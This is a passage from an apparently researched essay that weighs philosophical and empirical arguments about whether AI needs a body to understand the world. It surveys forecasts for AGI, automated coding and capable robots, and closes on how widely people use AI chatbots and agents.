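The step from "conceivable" to "possible" is controversial in philosophy, and Chalmers describes his case as a brisk overview. He doesn't claim that language models think, only that their lack of senses doesn't prove they don't. He concedes that a pure thinker could not fully grasp what red looks like or know how to ride a bicycle, and that its ideas of space might be purely mathematical. For physical work, these concessions matter more than the rest of his argument, because a task like freeing a seized pipe joint is much more like riding a bicycle than proving a theorem.

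John Searle's Chinese Room argument is harder to answer with a test. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook so well that the written replies fool native speakers. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's argument applies to neural networks as well as symbolic AI, while Harnad's applies only to symbolic AI and describes a problem Harnad thought could be solved. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that adding cameras and microphones doesn't change Searle's conclusion. To the person in the room, their signals would just be more symbols to look up.

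### Do words and pictures lead to the same place?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models trained on text and models trained on images are coming to organise the world in the same way, because both kinds of data reflect the same world. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, text and images are different shadows of the same objects, and larger models are better at working out what those objects are.

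Their mathematical argument uses a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose mugs appear in 10% of scenes, sinks in 5%, and both together in 2%. By chance they would appear together in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of scenes, so the PMI is ln(0.02 / 0.005) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Huh and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, a common kind of contrastive training produces vectors whose similarity equals the PMI plus a constant. If every scene has exactly one picture and one description, and neither loses any information, the co-occurrence counts are the same for pictures and text, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities.

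Colour is their best example. Models that learn from text alone arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours, with similar colours close together. Counting which colours occur together in photographs gives much the same arrangement.

But most descriptions leave out a lot. "She tightened the nut until it was snug" could describe many different amounts of force, and a photograph of the nut doesn't show how much she used either. Huh and colleagues accept that models can converge only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information. They also say robotics has not shown the same convergence, partly because slow, expensive hardware limits the data.

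To measure convergence between vision and language models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. The average share of matches was higher for better language models, but it reached only 0.16, or fewer than two in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

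### Later tests of the hypothesis

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the agreement is real but rough. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that bigger models can score higher simply because their representations contain more numbers and they have more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions so they no longer belonged to their images, and measured how high the scores still went.

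The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on the count of shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

"Neighbour" is a loose term when there are only 1,024 items to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared a vision model and a language model on much larger collections:

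| Items to choose from | Agreement on the nearest ten | Agreement on the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer exists, but among millions of items each finds something closer, and they choose differently. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may find another car seen from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make, whatever the angle. Size alone does not explain the drop in agreement, because two vision models, or two language models, agreed much better on the large collections. Agreement on the nearest 1% of items held steady, so the models do share broad categories.

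Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, and beyond that length the models still arranged the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continues on older language tests.

The difference matters for robots because gripping an object depends on details such as where its handle is. Reading can teach a model that mugs have handles and belong near sinks, but it is much less likely to produce an internal map that separates a mug with its handle on the left from one with its handle at the back. GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern when it controls robot arms, choosing objects well but doing poorly at placement. This evidence is only suggestive, because Astra was not trained on text alone.

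Even perfect agreement between two networks' representations would not settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a pattern in a network appears for horses and also for cows on a dark night, it could mean "horse", with occasional mistakes, or "horse or cow in the dark". Statistics cannot be used to tell which, and two networks could share the same ambiguity. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task, which would give action a role in determining what the representation means.

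### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument from skill in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that experts mostly don't follow rules. A plumber can feel that a joint is about to give, but can't write down how she knows, because her skill comes from years of handling pipes. Programs at the time worked from explicit rules and facts, so Dreyfus concluded that they could never reproduce this kind of expertise, or the common sense that depends on it.

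Dreyfus's criticism of rule-based programs has held up, but neural networks don't need anyone to write the rules down. Chalmers adds that the gap between knowing facts and having skills seems small in these systems. Researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt a language model's representations to control a body, with only brief extra training. Chalmers suggests that reading huge amounts of text may supply much of the background that Dreyfus thought came only from living in the world. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) partly support this, though they still need robot recordings to learn the movements themselves.

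In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks argued that reason must be fairly simple once a creature can act. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings, but far less time to get from there to language and reason. This reasoning resembles the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox, but Brooks also concluded from it that engineers should start with simple creatures that cope with the real world.

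Rodney Brooks thought detailed internal models of the world got in the way, and that a robot should use the world "as its own model" by looking again. He built his robots in layers. One layer avoided obstacles, another on top of it made the robot wander, and so on. One of these robots, Herbert, roamed offices collecting empty drink cans.

The main objection is that AI has since developed in the opposite order. Models learned to write essays and prove theorems before any of them could reliably collect drink cans. A skill that took evolution a long time to produce isn't necessarily the basis for every other skill, especially when machines can copy the written results of human thinking. But Brooks was right about some practical aspects of control. Today's legged robots still have a fast layer that keeps them balanced without waiting for the slower planning layer, and direct control works by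 looking again after every movement.

### The case against joining the senses together

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, argues that adding pictures, sound and movement to a language model doesn't answer all these objections. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he predicts that the approach is "sure to fail in the near term" to produce human-level AGI, by which he means AI that can also repair a car, untie a knot and cook.

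Spiegel starts with language models. Researchers trained a network on the moves of Othello games and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal numbers. This suggested that the network had learned a model of the game by predicting moves. Spiegel replies that a list of moves fully determines an Othello board, but no description fully determines a kitchen. People can play Othello with pen and paper, but they can't wash dishes that way. The network had also learned rules that don't always hold, such as that one square must be empty if it wasn't played before a particular neighbouring square.

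He suspects that language models rely on similar shortcuts. A person knows that "the fridge is in the apple" is wrong because fridges are bigger than apples. A model could instead learn a grammar in which "the apple" may go in "the fridge" but never the reverse. With enough text, it could learn millions of such rules and sound as if it understood size.

Spiegel believes that combining several senses does not solve this, because developers usually process each sense separately and then force the results into a shared set of vectors. Each vector leaves out details that a separate part of the model has to fill in when it produces text, an image or a movement. The model's representation of a mug is therefore scattered across parts that may be inconsistent with each other. He would prefer one system for all perception and one for all actions, from writing to handling objects, with training through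 interaction.

Models trained on all kinds of input from the start fit this description less well than models with attached encoders, though they too may contain separate parts. Astra's direct control of a robot arm is a more serious problem for Spiegel's argument. Astra writes the gripper's next position the same way it writes a sentence, so one system produces both words and actions, much as Spiegel recommends. Grammatical shortcuts also don't easily explain how Astra could still lift objects after researchers turned its pictures upside down.

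His prediction has held so far. No multimodal model can repair a car, and Astra failed in every attempt to insert a plug on a real robot. But the evidence doesn't show that separate senses caused these failures, since slow responses and missing touch data could explain much of them.

Spiegel also argues that models learn only the finished concepts that people have refined over hundreds of thousands of years. A model could use every existing concept well and still be poor at forming a new one from a few experiences, as a plumber might need to do with a type of fitting that no manual describes. Experiments with robots haven't tested this argument.

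### Why predicting words is easier than predicting the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the main problem is how language models learn. In a 2022 essay that Chalmers quotes, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that such models' knowledge "begins and ends with more words".

LeCun's technical argument starts with how a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This works because there are only perhaps 100,000 possible tokens. A model can't list every possible next frame of a video in the same way. Even a small image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and with 256 levels for each, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. If a model instead produces a single best guess, it tends to blur the possible outcomes together.

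An agent still has to predict what its actions will do. LeCun therefore wants AI to learn world models that predict a summary of the next scene and ignore unpredictable details. A robot pouring water needs to predict whether the mug will overflow, but not where each drop will land.

Other methods have got around part of the problem. Flow matching handles alternatives without listing them or blurring them together, and models can also divide images into tokens. A robot that gets a new picture after each movement can correct some mistakes it failed to predict, though not irreversible ones such as spilling water. LeCun's argument is now stronger as a case that world models are more efficient than as a proof that other methods can't work.

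The argument also only partly supports the need for a body. A system could learn a great deal about falling mugs from video alone, but watching wouldn't let it try something and see whether its own action caused the result.

### What robot experiments can settle

The best evidence yet on physical work comes from tests of direct control. Astra almost always managed to pick up and place rigid objects on real robots. Unless Astra's original training included a lot of robot data, this shows that a model can do some physical work without first learning through a body. It is still plausible that other physical work requires such learning. Force readings helped Astra with contact tasks, so some of its trouble came from missing information rather than a lack of physical experience, but many attempts still failed even with the readings.

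These experiments provide much less evidence about efficient learning, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much data went into Astra. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the teenager has already spent some 17 years moving around, but LeCun also argues that this earlier experience is what makes such fast learning possible.

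The Motus2 experiment is more informative. The robot learned a lot from human video, then improved greatly again with about a thousandth as many hours of additional data, mostly from robots. The robot data came last, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but an hour of it seems to help far more than an hour of human video. The video also showed human hands at work, so a model may not need its own body if it can learn from how people use theirs.

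No robot experiment can settle the claim about meaning. If a robot fitted every valve perfectly, Searle would still deny that it understood the word "valve", because his argument already assumes perfect behaviour. Failure wouldn't prove a lack of understanding either, since a retired plumber whose hands no longer work still knows what a valve is. Full capability is about what a system can do, so meaning matters to it only if a lack of understanding makes the system's work worse.

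### Do thinking and handling come apart?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that anyone can neatly separate cognitive from physical intelligence. In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she lists the idea that intelligence is all in the brain among the field's common fallacies. Human thought seems closely tied to the body, emotions and common sense, and researchers have little reason to assume that they can separate a "pure" intelligence from these. If she is right, definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive tasks may describe something that can't exist on its own.

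The strongest reply to Mitchell is that machines can already reason surprisingly well without comparable physical skill. Astra solves nearly all the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but can't plug in a cable. Mitchell's evidence is mainly about people, whose brains developed along with their bodies, and a machine may not share that history.

But even Chalmers's pure thinker could do mathematics. Other computer work depends on an intuitive understanding of physical objects. GPT-5.5's malformed 3D model of a bathroom and Astra's mistake about the mug on the peg were both failures to understand how objects fit together, not problems with motors.

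Freelance projects offer a way to test Mitchell's doubt. If models trained without physical interaction improve as quickly at architecture and product design as at writing and programming, thinking about objects probably doesn't depend on handling them. If their progress on the spatial jobs falls steadily behind, AI may not be able to do some computer work until robots improve.

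## When do forecasters expect it, and why do they differ?

Most forecasters expect AI to master computer work well before physical work, but they can disagree by decades about when either will happen. Some also use "AGI" to mean quite different things, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

### Forecasts for computer work

Two of the forecasters are Demis Hassabis and the AI Futures Project. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and is now chief scientist at its parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a research group whose best-known members are Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress.

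In the table, a person's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A group's median is the middle answer.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's software engineers | Median mid-2028 |
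| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | Median mid-2030 |
| Metaculus members, July 2026 | The easier AGI question | August 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Legg's forecast has been unusually steady. In 2024 he stood by an earlier 50-50 prediction for 2028, according to AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder*. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it but thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The Decoder reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be about 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. But in 2024 he said practical deployment was "decades away", because AI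 had to become cheaper and its use in robotics had to mature.

Hassabis has changed his dates several times:

| When he spoke | Forecast for AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

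The first forecast comes from Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, and the December and October forecasts come from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Marcus (2026) quotes the other two in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. In January 2026, Hassabis included physical intelligence in AGI and said that robotics was still "way off". In October, he used AGI to mean human-level cognition, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His forecast may therefore have changed partly because he was using a different definition. Tom's Guide adds that Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. Marcus prefers Hassabis's January position and does not expect AGI this decade.

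The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions don't combine exactly. The institute's superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

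### Calculating a date for automated coding

The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, the automated coder, which is AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again that summer.

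Its simplest method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that an automated coder corresponds to 20, and that the doubling time is five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months, or the spring of 2028. Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on the inputs:

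| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months left | Arrival, counting from summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

All these inputs come from the AI Futures Project. The uplift of 4 is from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much their own product helps them. The two lowest values are from a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks its results were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

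The group also extrapolated the length of the software tasks AI can complete and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and every method assumes that a recent trend will continue. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thinks the model is overconfident. He lowers its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

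These forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates should be later if governments or companies slow development. An automated coder could still be bad at most other computer work. The group separately forecasts when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone is less than two and a half years away.

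### Forecasts that include physical work

Forecasts that include physical work are generally later and cover a wider range of years:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Xingxing of Unitree, October 2026 | Robots that can do most tasks in most unfamiliar places | 2027–2029 |
| Wang Xiaogang of ACE Robotics, August 2026 | Broad commercial use of robots with general models | 2031–2032 |
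| Metaculus members, July 2026 | The harder AGI question | October 2032 |
| Brooks, September 2025 | Profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity | After 2035 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that beat people at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| The same researchers | Machines that can do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

The two Metaculus dates are 50 months apart, but that gap may not match the extra time robots will need. The harder question also has a tougher Turing test, and if that turned out to be the last obstacle, robots might be ready in 2029 and the gap would be the same. The gap could also be too small, since the model car task is easier than much of a plumber's work. It suggests little more than that forecasters expect a delay of years rather than decades.

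The AI Impacts survey predates GPT-6 Astra's control of robot arms by almost two years, so its respondents might give earlier dates now. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the median forecast for when machines will beat people at every task had already moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. These repeated shifts toward earlier dates suggest that researchers were too cautious before, though they may have overcorrected since.

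People have also made narrower forecasts about household robots. In July 2026, Metaculus members gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would cost less than $20,000 by 2030. Many robots already cost less than that, so forecasters are mainly uncertain about what counts as "general-purpose" and "learning". Metaculus lists doubts about how to settle the question among the factors that make a "yes" more likely.

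The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) reports that AI experts estimated robots could do 39% of household work by 2033, averaged over 17 tasks. Most of them expected automated grocery shopping within ten years. But a program can order groceries without touching anything, so the average is weaker evidence about how well robots will handle objects than it seems.

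### What robot makers predict

Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, often talks about the "ChatGPT moment" for robots, when they suddenly become useful for almost anything. He defines it as a robot completing about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, guided only by spoken or written instructions. That is well short of full capability, since a robot that barely met this standard, and failed every task in the other 20% of settings, would complete only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the tasks it was given.

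His forecasts go back several years:

| When he spoke | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A large AI model for general-purpose robots | By the end of 2025 |
| August 2025 | The breakthrough in one to three years, or three to five at the latest | 2026–2030 |
| November 2025 | A humanoid that fetches water in a venue it has never seen | By November 2026 |
| 20 August 2026 | The breakthrough in two to three years, under ideal conditions | 2028–2029 |
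| 12 October 2026 | One to two years | 2027–2028 |
| 22 October 2026 | One to three years | 2027–2029 |

Over two years, Wang has kept placing the breakthrough one to three years ahead. His first forecast appears in ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution* (2025), and the two from 2025 appear in 조's *中 유니트리 “빠르면 3년내 로봇산업 ‘챗GPT 모먼트’* (2025) and 鉅亨網's *具身智能即將爆發！*.

News reports have exaggerated Wang's latest change of mind. According to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026), he said in August that the breakthrough could take a decade. But Global Times' report on the August speech, *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026), gives two to three years. The speech's title included "The Next Decade of the Humanoid Robot Industry", which may have caused the confusion. If the decade figure came from that title,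 his forecast moved by about a year.

Wang attributes the change to Astra and thinks that a GPT-7 released in 2027 might "directly crack" the problem. Some evidence supports him. TechRadar reports that Stanford researchers connected a Unitree robot to Astra, and it cleaned up a kitchen it had never seen and fetched an object from a vague request. This resembles his 2025 water-fetching forecast, but he had said that any humanoid would be able to do it. In August 2026 he still described robots that almost grasp an object but can't correct the last small error, which he called the industry's biggest bottleneck worldwide.

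Unitree has a lot to gain from optimism. Wang gave the August speech the day after the company listed its shares, which had closed up 460%. On 21 October, Unitree warned investors that its shares cost 388 times its annual earnings per share, a ratio about ten times the industry average, Global Times reports. The next day, Wang told a conference that the breakthrough could come as early as 2027. Even he expects homes to adopt robots last. He thinks commercial services may adopt them faster than factories, according to Feng in *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption*.

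Wang Xiaogang of ACE Robotics expects the breakthrough by the end of 2027 and broad commercial use four to five years later. His company wants to go public as soon as the rules allow, so it benefits from high expectations. But Reuters also reports that the company plans to deploy its models in at least 1,000 stores within a year and 10,000 within two, which outsiders can check.

In January 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that many robots run on, was asked how long humanoids would take to match human-level ability. He answered, "This year," according to *Jensen Huang is calling it* (Jacobs, 2026). By late November they were nowhere near it, and few were doing ordinary work. Huang had acknowledged that hands are hard to build and that robots need a sense of touch. He expected walking to improve first, then grasping, and fine dexterity last, and that order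 has proved much more accurate than his date.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

*AI 2027* is one of the easier forecasts to check because it gives specific dates and events, even where this made it more likely to be wrong. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The AI Futures Project estimates that real progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario did well on the automation of coding in early 2026. It was wrong about how much attention the public would pay to AI, and it predicted that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of the year, which has not happened.

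The group was grading its own work, and its members' forecasts have changed since. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Lifland's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown problems, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

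Broader panels have tended to be too cautious about software. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the longest programming task, measured by the time an expert would need, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model's figure was then 1.5 hours, and the panel's median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The same panel's median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2030. If the figure doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would reach eight hours in log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4 years, in the autumn of 2027.

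Mathematics may be another example. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Within about a year, OpenAI announced its proposed solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes. Anyone who had thought a solution was imminent would have given more than 60%, though an early solution wouldn't make a 60% forecast wrong, and the proof may not hold up.

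Sceptics have also made mistakes about robots. The annual *State of AI* report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find paying uses for them. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*. But investment is a poor measure of what a robot can do, and the same piece says the doubts about deployment may still prove right.

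So far, expert panels have underestimated progress in software, while Unitree and Nvidia have overestimated progress in robotics. The sample is small, but it is a reason to expect a longer gap between AI doing computer work and AI doing physical work than the robot makers predict.

### Would automated research solve robotics quickly?

The strongest reason to expect a short gap between AI that can do all computer work and fully capable AI is that AI might do the remaining work itself. Once AI can do research as well as people, companies could run huge numbers of copies to develop better robot models, simulators and hands. Robots could then help build more robots. On this view, the gap would be a few years, however hard robotics has been for human engineers.

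Unitree is already testing a small version of this in an internal trial, where AI helps write code, train a robot, deploy it, test it and use the results to improve the next version. People still check how the robot moves and whether it has done the task, but Wang expects them to do less as data accumulates. Members of the AI Futures Project also adjust their forecasts for automated hardware research, which their model leaves out. Halstead thinks that if it were included, AI would be quite unlikely to need five years or more to get from automated coding to top-expert level. He is writing mainly about computing hardware, but the same reasoning could apply to robot motors and hands.

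The models in Anthropic's robotics tests were mostly poor at training policies. Newer models are probably better, and a good simulator would let them test their work easily. This matters because AI is advancing fastest at work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% chance of completing programming projects that would take people years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the projects need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it expects AI to complete only projects that would take people hours or days.

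Walking on a flat floor is cheap to check in a simulator, whereas a corroded joint needs a real pipe. Faster coding does little to speed up tests on real pipes. Suppose a robotics project would take people ten years, half of it spent on thinking and programming and half on physical tests:

| Speed-up of thinking and programming | Half the work is physical tests | One-fifth is physical tests |
|---|---|---|
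| 2 times | 7.5 years | 6 years |
| 4 times | 6.3 years | 4 years |
| 20 times | 5.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Unlimited | 5 years | 2 years |

The shares are made up, but the pattern is general. Beyond a certain point, smarter researchers help mainly by finding ways to run fewer physical tests or run more of them at once.

Many tests can run in parallel. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 tries, engineers need about 3,000 tries in a row without a failure. At five minutes each, one robot would need 250 hours, but 100 robots would need 2.5 hours. Tests for wear are harder to speed up. A wire that has to survive 20 million bends takes more than seven months to test at one bend a second, and bending it faster might heat it in ways that normal use would not.

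Factories take years to build, which would delay the spread of capable robots much more than their invention. A single robot is enough to show that a machine can do a job.

Another reason for caution is that AI has not yet sped up research very much. Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold uplift covers only coding. For AI research as a whole, the AI Futures Project cites a private estimate by researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI multiplies labour by 1.7. Research itself speeds up by less than that if researchers have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Some experts doubt that even fully automated AI research would transform the economy. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey to find out where experts disagree most.

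Automated research would probably shorten the gap between automating computer work and automating physical work, perhaps by years, but is unlikely to reduce it to months. The gains should come first in walking, grasping and other skills that simulators reproduce well, and later in precise contact and durable hands.

### The assumptions behind early and late dates

Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues gave their panel identical questions and found that differences between experts still accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

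Forecasters who expect fully capable AI soon assume that present trends will get it most of the way there. Even people who build forecasting models rely partly on intuition for this. Lifland writes that, apart from the inputs to their model, he and Kokotajlo differ most on the level of "vibes" (AI Futures Project). To Kokotajlo, progress in coding agents feels as if it will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while to Lifland it feels slower. Lifland also thinks a shortage of training data could delay AI a little, at least where developers can't rely fully on artificial data.

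Forecasters who expect AGI late tend to think that something basic is missing. Bouchard (2025) argues in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that the missing ability is fast, efficient learning, which larger models would not provide. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000. That estimate is hard to defend, because many informed people consider AGI by then likely, and anyone who gave their view even a 1% chance of being right would have to choose a higher number.

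Hassabis agrees with part of the diagnosis. In January 2026, he thought AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). But he expects them soon, so the two disagree more about how long it will take to fill the gaps in today's models than about what those gaps are.

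Forecasts for physical work depend largely on whether robots lack the right software or the right hardware. In 2025, Wang Xingxing argued that robots had enough data and lacked only the right model design, which people might hope GPT-7 will provide. Brooks thinks robots lack touch and durable hands, which no language model can supply. If GPT-7 still can't plug in a cable with today's grippers and sensors, Brooks's explanation will look more plausible. If it can do so on robots already on sale, the forecast dates for physical work should move much closer to those for computer work.

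## How far will AI be part of daily life by the mid-2030s?

AI doesn't have to be fully capable to become part of ordinary life. Whether people use a product also depends on whether it is useful, whether they can afford it and whether they trust it. No model can yet do all the work that a competent person can, but more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week.

How far AI is part of daily life depends on the measure. The simplest is how often people use it. Others are whether it sees and hears what they do, whether they rely on it for company or for thinking, whether it acts physically around them, and whether it connects to their nervous systems. Over a billion people ask chatbots questions, while perhaps 100 have an implant that lets their brain control a computer.

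### Weekly users and daily minutes

ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users in October 2024, 800 million a year later and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to company figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The latest figure is about one in seven people worldwide. The number of users more than tripled in the first year but grew by only 50% in the second. If ChatGPT kept adding 400 million users a year, it would have 4.8 billion by the autumn of 2035. About six billion people use the internet today, so most people online would then use a chatbot every week, even without counting ChatGPT's rivals.

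Most people spend little time using AI chatbots. Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026* that the average user spends about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. For ChatGPT, that is about seven minutes a day. By comparison, the average mobile user spends more than 90 minutes a day on social media, according to 9to5Mac.

The research firm Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. TechSpot gives the firm's total for all of 2025 as 48 billion hours, which was less than 1% of the time people spent in mobile apps. If the figures are comparable, people spent about 31 billion hours in AI apps in the second half of 2025, so most of the increase had already happened by then. These figures exclude AI websites, where people spent another 23 billion hours in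 the first quarter of 2026.

Time spent using AI may become a worse measure of its role in daily life as it does more by itself. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, run all the time and act without a prompt. They monitor a user's email and calendar for changes, browse websites on their own cloud computers and can pay for purchases once the user confirms, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Someone whose agent rebooks a cancelled train may spend ten seconds on the task. By the mid-2030s, people could depend on AI much more while spending less time using it.

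*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so every day. Daily use was 34% among people aged 30 to 49 and 7% among those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*, 2026). The younger group will be about 40 to 60 in the mid-2030s, so average use would rise even if nobody changed their habits.

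People also tend to find more uses for a chatbot over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that after six months, users send 50% more messages a day than when they signed up and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

### Letting AI see and hear

About 250 million people use ChatGPT's voice features each week, roughly a fifth of all its users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The figure includes dictation, so it doesn't show how many people hold spoken conversations. ChatGPT and Gemini can also use a phone's camera during a conversation, but neither OpenAI nor Google seems to publish how many people use this feature.

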